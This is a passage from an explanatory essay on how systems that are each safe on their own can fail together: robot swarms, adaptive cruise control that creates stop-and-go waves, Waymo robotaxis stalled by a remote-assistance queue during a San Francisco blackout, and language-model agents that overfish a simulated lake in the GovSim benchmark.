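Kouvaros and Lomuscio worked through a version of the beacon swarm's rule, in which a robot turns back if too few of its neighbours can still hear a robot it has lost. They asked whether, on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, every robot knows that the swarm will eventually stay connected for good. The computed number was 16, and they state that a model checker would find the property false for 16 robots, so it fails for every swarm of 16 or more. This is weak evidence about the real beacon swarm, because they set the threshold for turning back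 to zero. Under their wording, a robot turns back only when the count is "less than" the threshold, so no robot would ever turn back. Even one check can also be enormous, since 16 robots on this grid have $100^{16}=10^{32}$ joint states, counting only position and heading. They had not yet built a tool for the procedure.

The method is little help in proving that robots never collide, because the grid stays the same size while the swarm grows. With 26 robots on 25 cells, at least two must share a cell, whatever rule they follow.

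Designers can also avoid the general problem by building a swarm whose safety follows from what each robot does locally. Coppola, Guo and colleagues did this in *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots* (2018) for robots that can sense only their immediate neighbours and cannot communicate. The designer lists the views that individual robots would have in the completed pattern. A robot whose view matches one on the list stays put. Any other robot moves around its neighbours, but only while they are still and only in ways that cannot cause a collision or split the swarm.

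A robot that senses eight surrounding positions has $2^8-1=255$ possible views with at least one neighbour, and a computer can check them all however many robots there are. The proof shows that some sequence of moves always leads to the pattern, but not how long it will take. The proof requires that the swarm starts as one connected group and that each robot can tell whether a neighbour is moving. Coppola and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

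The certificate and Robust MADER also cover any number of robots, each under its own conditions, because a collision happens between two robots, so proving that every pair is safe is enough. Other dangers can't be ruled out by checking pairs. The delivery robots could overload the lift as a group, even though no two of them could. Four robots at a crossroads can each be stuck waiting for the one on its right, although any two of them alone would have got through.

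## Cars that keep safe gaps and still create stop-and-go waves

Cars in a single lane can also cause trouble as a group even when each driver keeps a safe gap from the car ahead and nobody crashes. Traffic on a busy motorway sometimes slows to a standstill, creeps forward and speeds up again without any accident or roadworks. Traffic researchers call this a phantom jam. It travels backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave, because cars pull away at its front while others arrive at its back. These waves waste fuel and make drivers brake hard repeatedly.

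### A jam on an empty ring

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan published an experiment on a road with no bottleneck. About 20 people drove round a flat circular track 230 m long, each following the car in front. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, credit the group with the first experimental proof that traffic waves can form without bottlenecks or lane changes. Some traffic engineers have argued that every jam starts at a bottleneck, such as a merging lane, and that a phantom jam is one whose cause nobody has looked far enough to find.

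The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, each with about 11 m of track, including the length of the car. Traffic flowed smoothly at first. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports detailed data in which the jam appeared roughly ten minutes after the start. A cluster of slow cars then moved backwards round the ring, about as fast as a jam moves on a real motorway. In later runs with different numbers of cars, traffic at the same intermediate density sometimes flowed smoothly and sometimes jammed. Someone who knew the number of cars could therefore tell that a jam was possible, but not whether or when one would form.

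### How a small slowdown grows from car to car

The process is easier to follow with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap, because the car then obeys a formula. A common one is

$$\text{acceleration}=k_1(\text{gap}-\tau\cdot\text{own speed})+k_2(\text{speed of car ahead}-\text{own speed})$$

The target distance is how far the car travels during the time gap $\tau$. $k_1$ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and $k_2$ sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. With $k_1=0.1$, $k_2=0.4$ and $\tau=1.2$ seconds, a car driving at 20 m/s keeps a gap of 24 m.

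Now the car ahead slows to 19 m/s and stays at that speed. The follower starts to brake gently, at 0.4 m/s², and takes about five seconds to reach 19 m/s. By then the gap has shrunk to 22.2 m, which is 0.6 m less than the 22.8 m target for that speed. The follower can regain that distance only by driving slower than the car ahead for a while, so its speed dips to about 18.92 m/s before it recovers. The third car therefore has to respond to a drop of 1.08 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

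An engineer who tested this follower alone would find nothing wrong, because it never gets dangerously close and soon settles at the right speed and distance. The extra 0.08 m/s matters only because every car behind it adds its own extra.

### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from each car to the one behind. To find out when the formula achieves this, let $x$ be the difference between the speed of the car ahead and its normal speed, and $y$ the same for the follower. The gap changes at the rate $x-y$. Taking the rate of change of both sides of the formula (each dot stands for one rate of change) gives

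$$\ddot y=k_1(x-y-\tau\dot y)+k_2(\dot x-\dot y)$$

Any small disturbance is a sum of regular swings, some fast and some slow. The equation is linear, so each swing passes down the line independently of the others. If the car ahead swings at a frequency of $\omega$ (which is $2\pi$ divided by the time one swing takes), the follower settles into swings of the same frequency but a different size. Let $|G|$ be the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the swing ahead. Substituting $x=e^{i\omega t}$ and $y=Ge^{i\omega t}$ into the equation gives

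$$|G|^2=\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+(k_1\tau+k_2)^2\omega^2}$$

The swing does not grow if the top of this fraction is no larger than the bottom. After multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by $\omega^2$, that becomes

$$\omega^2+k_1\left(k_1\tau^2+2k_2\tau-2\right)\ge 0$$

This has to hold for every swing, including very slow ones, for which $\omega^2$ is almost zero. The part in brackets must therefore not be negative, so the line is string stable if

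$$k_1\tau^2+2k_2\tau\ge 2$$

For the cars above, the left-hand side is $0.144+0.96=1.104$, so they fail the condition. The fastest-growing swing has a period of about 34 seconds and gets 6.75% larger with each car. With $\tau=2$ seconds, the left-hand side is $0.4+1.6=2$, which just meets the condition. The table shows what happens to a 34-second swing that starts at 1 m/s.

| Follower | Swing with $\tau=1.2$ s | Swing with $\tau=2$ s |
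|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.07 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
| 5th | 1.39 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| 10th | 1.92 m/s | 0.69 m/s |
| 20th | 3.69 m/s | 0.47 m/s |

In traffic that averages 10 m/s, the 36th follower would come to a stop in every swing. The formula explains how a wave too small to notice can grow until cars stop, but it is no longer realistic beyond that point because it would have cars farther back moving in reverse.

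Only swings that take longer than about 21 seconds grow in this example. A quick tap on the brakes fades as it passes down the line, so a road test with short, sharp disturbances could miss the problem completely. (The condition covers repeated swings. After a single permanent slowdown, a car with $\tau=2$ still dips about 1.6% too far.)

Lengthening the gap from 36 m to 60 m at 30 m/s cuts the flow in a lane of 5 m cars from about 2,630 to about 1,660 cars an hour. A designer could instead keep the shorter gap and raise $k_2$ to about 0.78, so that the car reacts almost twice as strongly to speed differences, but sensor delays make the condition harder to meet. A rule that keeps the same distance at every speed has $\tau=0$, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero and the line of cars never meets it.

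### What one car can work out about the others

A car that senses only the car ahead can predict how braking will affect a long line of cars, provided the others use the same rule. It can use its own $k_1$, $k_2$ and $\tau$ to calculate the factor by which it enlarges a disturbance, then raise that factor to the twentieth power for twenty cars. A pocket calculator is enough for this, whereas the robot in the corridor needed the position of every nearby robot and a fast simulator. The car still cannot predict when someone ahead will brake.

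The cars can also all make the same forecast without harm. At the loading platform, the robots made a shared forecast false by all reacting to it, but if every car lengthens its gap because it expects a wave, the wave shrinks and each car's precaution makes the others' more effective.

Getting drivers to act on the forecast may be harder. The first follower's speed swings by only 1.07 m/s, so its driver has little reason to accept a longer gap. Most of the benefit goes to strangers far behind, and other drivers may cut into the gap.

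In mixed traffic, a car can't predict how much a swing will grow from its own rule alone. The total growth is the product of every car's separate factor, so the car also needs the response functions of cars it cannot see, and human drivers don't follow fixed numbers. A few cautious cars make little difference. If one of the twenty followers switches to $\tau=2$, the last swing falls only from 3.7 to 3.3 m/s. Nearly two thirds of the cars would have to switch to stop the 34-second swing from growing, and slower swings would still grow.

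With better control rules, fewer automated cars are needed to calm traffic. In a simulated example in *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022), every fourth car had to be automated to calm unstable human traffic. When the automated car could also respond to radio signals from a car behind it, one automated and two connected cars out of twelve were enough. A fleet of driverless cars from one company comes closer to the simple case, at least on roads where the fleet makes up most of the traffic.

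### Cruise control systems on sale

Carmakers don't publish their formulas, but outsiders can measure how a car responds, much as researchers measure response functions in language models. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, while the test car followed on cruise control. They fitted the formula above to the recordings, adding a sensor delay and a fixed distance for standing traffic.

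All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. Even without the delay, which only reduces stability, $k_1\tau^2+2k_2\tau$ would need to be at least 2 for a model to be string stable. The fitted values put it between 0.30 and 0.89 across the fourteen combinations of model and setting.

They then tested a real line of eight cars. Seven cars of the same model, set to the shortest gap, followed a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last car slowed to below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, and the system returned control to the driver. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph over seven cars, or about 23% per car.

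The two-car tests were therefore enough to predict that a line of eight would be unstable, although they underestimated the severity of the instability. In a simulation based on those tests, the last car slowed by only 21 mph. A manufacturer could have made the same prediction before selling the car.

Gunter and colleagues did not compare these systems with human drivers, and they warn that cruise control might still enlarge disturbances less than people do. At the longest gap setting, the simulated disturbance also grew much more slowly for that model. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested a 2015 luxury electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. They found that an unstable system could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length, which fits the calculation above, in which the faster swings fade.

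### One car that damps the wave

On a ring, a disturbance eventually comes back to the car where it started, and it dies out if the factors by which each car multiplies it have a product less than 1. Twenty cars that each enlarge a swing by 6.75% enlarge it 3.7 times in total, so one more car could cancel the growth by passing on less than 27% of what reaches it. To do that, the extra car has to stop copying the car ahead, because keeping a slightly longer gap reduces the swing far too little. The car with $\tau=2$ still passes on 96%.

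Stern and colleagues tried this on a 260 m ring in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars. They controlled the speed of one car while a person steered it. They told the other drivers to imagine rush hour and catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the traffic on purpose. Waves appeared within three minutes in all three experiments.

The controlled car tried to hold the average speed of the traffic. At that speed it covers the same distance as a car that keeps speeding up and slowing down, while the gap in front of it widens and narrows. In the first experiment, an outside observer chose the target speed and the car kept to it unless the gap became too short. The car began to slow down at a gap of 6 m when it was moving at the same speed as the car ahead, and at larger gaps the faster it was catching up, such as 15 m when closing in at 3 m/s. In the second experiment, a trained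 driver did much the same by hand, with the observer supplying the average speed. In the third, the car calculated the average from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap.

The table compares the traffic while the wave was present with the best period under control.

| | Automatic, target from observer | Trained driver | Automatic, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
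| Hard braking (times per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Cars passing per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The target speed had to be close to the traffic's average speed. In the first experiment, 7.5 m/s almost exactly matched that average and worked best. At 8 m/s the controlled car kept catching up with the traffic, and the wave returned. The car that relied on its own estimate, without outside information, did less well: a second wave formed, which it then also damped. A car can still usefully estimate what the group is doing from its own recent motion, because it has been through the same wave as the other cars.

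These are three single runs, and the comparison uses only the best period of each. The wave returned when the researchers switched off the control in the first two, which is good evidence that the controlled car made the difference. The larger doubt is whether this would work on real roads with several lanes. To absorb a 34-second swing in speed of 3.7 m/s, a car needs a gap that can grow or shrink by about 20 m. Other drivers may pull into a gap that size, and Stern and colleagues warn that such lane changes can start new waves.

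### A hundred cars near Nashville

Some of the same researchers tested the idea on a real motorway in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they put 100 controlled cars, almost all Nissan Rogues, into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24, near Nashville. The team hired more than 150 drivers, who did the steering and switched on the system whenever they were in their assigned lanes. 276 cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of the road.

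The control system's central computer estimated the traffic speed along the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A small computer in each car combined this target with the car's own sensor readings. On the Nissans, this computer could not control the engine or brakes directly, so it changed the cruise control setting by imitating button presses.

The central computer had data on much more of the road than any driver could see, but its commercial traffic data was about three minutes late and averaged over sections of roughly half a mile. A typical wave moves backwards at about 5 m/s, so in three minutes it travels 900 m, which is longer than one of those sections. To make up for the delay, the computer also used the speeds and positions that the controlled cars reported every second.

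The team also needed a model of how other drivers would respond. They recorded 772 km of human driving on the same road and replayed it in a simulator as the motion of the lead car. The controlled car drove behind the lead car, followed by simulated human drivers whose settings made them string unstable. The controller they chose for the Nissans learned by trial and error in this simulator. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller of this kind for the same road and reports notable fuel savings with few controlled cars and only a partial view of the traffic.

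The cars did not remove the waves completely, and Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to do so. In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the team, had promised steadier rides and lower fuel use but not an end to congestion. The controllers were on for only 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November, when the drivers were more used to them and the connection was more reliable.

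The best evidence from these two days is a single wave on 16 November. It shrank as two cars with active controllers drove through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers did, and shrank again as several cars with active controllers followed. An area of high fuel use also coincided with a cluster of inactive controllers that day, but nothing similar happened the next day. Lee and colleagues say only that the cars may have helped. Some drivers may have taken over from the controllers because the traffic was already bad, and two days of traffic can differ for many other reasons.

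*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes one car in the same test that drove differently from the rest in one of the four lanes. The car reduced swings in speed and speed differences between vehicles. This suggests that a single car can damp a wave outside the ring, at least locally, even where other drivers can change lanes.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15 to 20% for traffic around the controlled cars, not for the whole road. The abstract of the main paper, published in a journal in 2025 as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes the control system but gives no figure for its effect.

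*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses a much longer record of ordinary traffic, covering nine weeks of weekday mornings on the same road from May to July 2024, and feeds the speeds of virtual vehicles into an emissions model. Nine weeks should even out the differences between days that make the 2022 test hard to interpret. But the study estimates how far emissions could fall if traffic were smoother, and researchers would still have to show that a few controlled cars can smooth it.

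## Robotaxis that blocked streets during a power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, blocked streets in San Francisco after a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The taxis blocked the streets because too many of them were waiting for help from the same small group of people. This differs from a stop-and-go wave, in which each car reacts to the one ahead.

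Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in the early days of its service, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. *Response of Waymo LLC* (Davidson, Stoddard and Vu, 2026), a filing to the company's state regulator, adds that the car waits in place until someone answers, which usually happens promptly.

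Most crossings went well even that Saturday, when the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals. But the power cut produced many requests close together, and the staff fell behind.

### From the first dark lights to the suspension

Power began to fail at about 1:09 p.m., according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Davidson and colleagues say the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

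Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not continue without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county transport authority, for example, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than were in the area. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so nobody outside the company knows how many were due to slow answers.

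SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo out of their way. Another stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number is probably higher, because most people had more urgent things to do than file reports. However, SFMTA admits that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

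Waymo could have suspended service earlier. At a city hearing in March, its incident manager said that Waymo had wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. In Fortune (2025), the self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because the rule to stop and ask was part of the software.

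### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo has not published how many requests came in per minute or how fast staff answered them, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose 600 cars are driving in a blackout. Each moving car asks for help once every 40 minutes on average, then stands still until it gets an answer. The staff answer 10 requests a minute.

At first all 600 cars are moving, and they send $600/40=15$ requests a minute. The queue therefore grows by five a minute. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls as the queue gets longer. If $W$ cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

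$$\frac{600-W}{40}=10\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=200$$

With 200 cars in the queue and 10 answers a minute, each car waits 20 minutes. Each request is reasonable on its own, since a short pause does little harm and a wrong decision at a crossroads could kill someone. Together, the requests keep a third of the fleet stopped in the street.

The queue takes a while to build up. After $t$ minutes, it contains on average $200\,(1-e^{-t/40})$ cars.

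| Minutes since requests rose | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 106 | 11 minutes |
| 60 | 155 | 16 minutes |
| 120 | 190 | 19 minutes |

Waymo took about 55 minutes from the rise in requests to the suspension. An operator who reacted after that long would have some 150 cars to deal with, compared with 44 for one who reacted after 10 minutes.

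The staff can keep only 400 cars moving, whatever the size of the fleet. If the company sends out 800 cars, 400 of them end up waiting. If it sends out 400, about 16 are waiting on average, because requests sometimes come in bunches, and almost as many cars are moving as with a fleet of 600. Near this limit, small changes in the cars' behaviour matter just as much as the size of the fleet. If each car sent a request once every 80 minutes, 600 cars would send 7.5 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form.

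The real queue may have been worse than this simple version. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Suppose one answer in five goes to a car that is boxed in and has to ask again. The staff then free only eight cars a minute, so 280 cars wait instead of 200, and the average wait rises from 20 to 35 minutes. Smith was speculating about the cause before Waymo had explained it, but a badly ordered queue would worsen the effects of any staff shortage.

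### What one car could have known

A car at a dark crossroads could measure how long it had been waiting. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that it could also tell how many cars were in the blackout, how many were already in the queue, or how fast the staff were working. With those three numbers, most of the forecast would have been easy, because the cars run the same software and each could have used its own tendency to ask staff for help to predict what the others would do.

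The operator had access to all three and could have broadcast them. A car that knows 150 others are waiting and staff clear 10 requests a minute can calculate that it would wait 15 minutes for help. It could then park before reaching the next traffic light without power. The length of the queue alone would have been a poor warning early on, because 44 waiting cars and a four-minute delay look harmless. To foresee the 200, a car also needs to know that 15 requests arrive each minute while staff clear only 10.

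Without a broadcast, a car could estimate the queue from its own delays, but only after waiting in the road. A car that has just waited 12 minutes could calculate from the staff's usual speed that about 120 cars were probably ahead of it.

### Three ways to shorten the queue

One remedy is for each car to estimate the fleet's demand and ask less often when the staff are overloaded. In the example, the queue would stop being a problem if cars asked in only 60% of the cases where they now ask, which would reduce requests to nine a minute. The cars would then settle the other six cases a minute, or 360 an hour, without human review. Their estimates could also all be wrong in the same direction, since a car in the middle of the blackout sees dark lights everywhere and may conclude that the whole fleet is in trouble. If every car stops asking at the same estimated queue length, the queue empties,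 they all start asking again, and the staff face another surge. As at the loading platform, it would help if each car decided at random whether to ask.

The operator could instead set a central limit. Limiting only requests would leave the street blocked, because a car that isn't allowed to ask for help still stands at the crossroads. The limit has to apply to the number of cars that might need help, for example by parking 200 of the 600 at the kerb. In the example, this barely reduces service, since about 200 would have been standing in traffic anyway. But the operator has to notice the surge in time, and the plan fails if it loses contact with the cars. A strict limit could also hold up a car with an urgent problem behind others with trivial ones. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, and SFCTA reports that the company has set up a kind of triage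 for operational problems.

The third remedy, and the main one Waymo chose, is to change what a car does by default. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This prevents a queue of requests from forming. It also removes a human check when traffic is most unusual, with police directing it by hand and people driving through crossings without stopping. Because the cars share the same software, any error in how it handles one kind of crossroads will affect them all.

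Another possible default is for the car to leave the traffic lane before waiting. Smith argues that a car that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as "level 4", the industry's label for cars that can reach safety without a human taking over. But the car may find no free space at the kerb, or may have to cross a chaotic junction to reach one.

For a power cut, the blackout setting looks like the best of these options, with a limit on the number of cars as a backup. Estimates by individual cars add little when the operator can count the cars. But the setting helps only with dark traffic lights, and the later stoppages in 2026 had other causes.

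### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

The incident closest in scale happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic on main roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists 100 or more stopped robotaxis. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives 80 to 100, and describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The police reported no injuries.

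The cause seems to have been different. 凤凰网科技 attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. The police said only that a system failure was the likely cause, and Baidu had still not published an explanation by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the lost connection is the right explanation, the Wuhan cars stopped because they all lost it at the same moment, without any queue of requests. In that case, forecasting the fleet's demand would not have helped, and a broadcast could not have reached the disconnected cars. Stopping in fast traffic on an elevated road is dangerous even for a single car, so a good local check might have caught the problem, whereas the San Francisco queue appears only when many cars send requests at once. In both cases, a cautious rule for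 one car became much more harmful when something made the whole fleet follow it at once.

Waymo's cars got stuck again in San Francisco on 4 July, when dozens were caught in traffic after the fireworks. Some ran out of charge while idling and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Each dead car may have lengthened the jam, causing others to use up more of their batteries. The mayor wrote to the state that manual overrides for emergency crews had reportedly failed too (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

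### How regulators responded

California's regulators had trouble getting the facts at first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused to give the number of stopped cars at a conference in January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the main figures three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not disclose how many remote staff it has per car, although it said it has about 70 in total.

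SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. The queue supports this request, because once the staff are all busy, each extra car on the road adds one more stopped car. The state has so far taken smaller steps. In May it asked Waymo how the company protects passengers during major disruptions, and in August it approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the December power cut and feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trams. The commission's staff ruled that such objections belonged with the motor vehicle department or in a separate process for making new rules.

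Other measures deal more directly with blocked streets. An analysis for the California Legislature lists state rules under which companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and officials can order cars to leave an area within two minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a plan to fine companies, starting in October, if their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A state bill, SB 1246, would require manufacturers to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions, according to the summary on CalMatters. That capacity helps only if enough people are free to answer. In the invented example, the staff would have to clear 15 requests a minute instead of 10, and many staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

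China's response was harsher at first. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that the authorities suspended robotaxi permits for several months after the Wuhan incident and allowed them again in July. Apollo Go returned to some of the city's outer districts in August. A draft national standard would also require a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help with its own systems, which would rule out designs that only keep the car stopped until someone answers.

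## Language-model agents sharing a fishery

The robotaxis used up a few remote workers' time, but that time was free again the next day. Fish stocks recover less easily, because a fish caught today cannot breed. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulated lake to test whether language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses the actions) can sustain a shared resource. Researchers were still adapting the test, called GovSim, in September 2026.

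Five agents, normally all running the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month has four steps.

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch. It earns $1,000 a ton, and its instructions are to maximise its income over many months.
2. The simulator carries out all the choices at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it hands them out at random.
3. A "mayor" announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it.
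4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons first.

### Two tons too many

If each of the five agents takes 10 tons a month, 50 of the 100 tons remain and double back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons, they leave 40, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons but find only 40, so they catch 160 tons in all, compared with 600 in a year at 10 tons each.

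With $h$ tons in the lake and a catch of $x$ tons per agent, the stock does not shrink as long as

$$2(h-5x)\ge h \quad\Rightarrow\quad x\le \frac{h}{10}$$

One careless agent is enough to make the fishery collapse. If four agents take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 12, the stock falls to 96, 88, 72 and 40 tons in successive months, and the agents empty the lake in the fifth. An agent that checks only its own catch would see no problem, because it could take 50 tons a month forever if it fished alone.

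### How the 2024 models did

Piatti and colleagues tested more than a dozen models. They used the fishery and two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. They ran each model five times in each scenario. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
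| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models in the last row used up the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river were harder because the agents had to track two quantities, such as grass and sheep.

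When the four best models could not talk to each other, the share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points. Average survival time fell by only a month, which could be chance, and in the fishery every model lasted at least as long without talking. Conversation seems to have mattered more in the harder versions, such as the river, where GPT-4o lasted 9.2 months with conversation and 2.4 months without it.

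### Models that could find the limit but did not use it

To find out what went wrong, the researchers gave each model 150 short problems of each kind about a lake with a given stock of fish. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Problem | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock from everyone's catch | 16 | 50 | 74 |
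| Find the largest sustainable catch if all catch the same | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Find it without that assumption in the question | 76 | 71 | 100 |
| Choose how much to catch (correct if sustainable) | 4 | 35 | 53 |

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most failures happened because the agents couldn't form and analyse hypotheses about how their actions would affect the group in the long run. Models that did better on tests of this kind of reasoning also kept the resource going for longer. This is weak evidence that poor reasoning caused the failures, since the larger models tended to do better at everything.

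"Inability" may also be too strong a word, because Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit but rarely did so before choosing its catch. It found the limit every time it was asked to, in most cases even without the hint that all agents catch the same amount. But when asked only how much to catch, it stayed within the limit just 4% of the time, and its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

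### "What if everybody does that?"

Moral philosophers have long used this question to test whether an action is acceptable, and psychologists have found that people use it too. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence based on the question to each agent's memory, telling it that the stock would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a certain amount. The simulator filled in the amount, which is 10 tons per agent for a full lake.

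Across models and scenarios, the resource lasted four months longer on average. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku went from surviving none of their runs to surviving all of them. On the pasture, however, Llama-3-70B still used up all the grass in the first month of every run, even with the sentence.

The sentence both raises the question and supplies the answer, so an agent can copy the number without thinking about anyone else. For Llama-3-70B, which could already find the number, the sentence probably worked mostly as a reminder. Weaker models may have gained more from the number itself. Separating the two effects would require a test that gives agents the number alone.

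Asking "what if everyone did this?" gives a good forecast when the agents are alike, because each agent can use its own choice to predict everyone else's. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), five agents running GPT-4o-mini each took exactly 20 tons in the first month, a fifth of the fish in the lake, and left none. Any agent that had asked what would happen if everyone took 20 tons would have predicted the result exactly. With the added sentence, all five took 10 tons every month for a year.

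### Does the failure persist?

Curvo and colleagues ran the fishery three times with each model. The models that the original study had also tested passed or failed as before. DeepSeek-V3, which was new at the time, lasted the full year. A second replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also reproduced the original claims about model size.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the story, in which housemates had to clear rubbish before it made the house unlivable. The arithmetic was equivalent, but most of the models that had emptied the lake now lasted the whole year. Some groups discussed taking turns, which never came up in the lake version. The failures therefore depended on the story as well as the arithmetic, and a model's result in one setting is a poor guide to its result in another.

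In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models with an extra rule that permanently removes any agent whose catch and savings total less than 7 tons in a month. Five agents sharing a full lake therefore have to take between 7 and 10 tons each. The table shows percentages of five runs per model.

| Model | Lake lasted 12 months | All five agents lasted too |
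|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80 | 60 |
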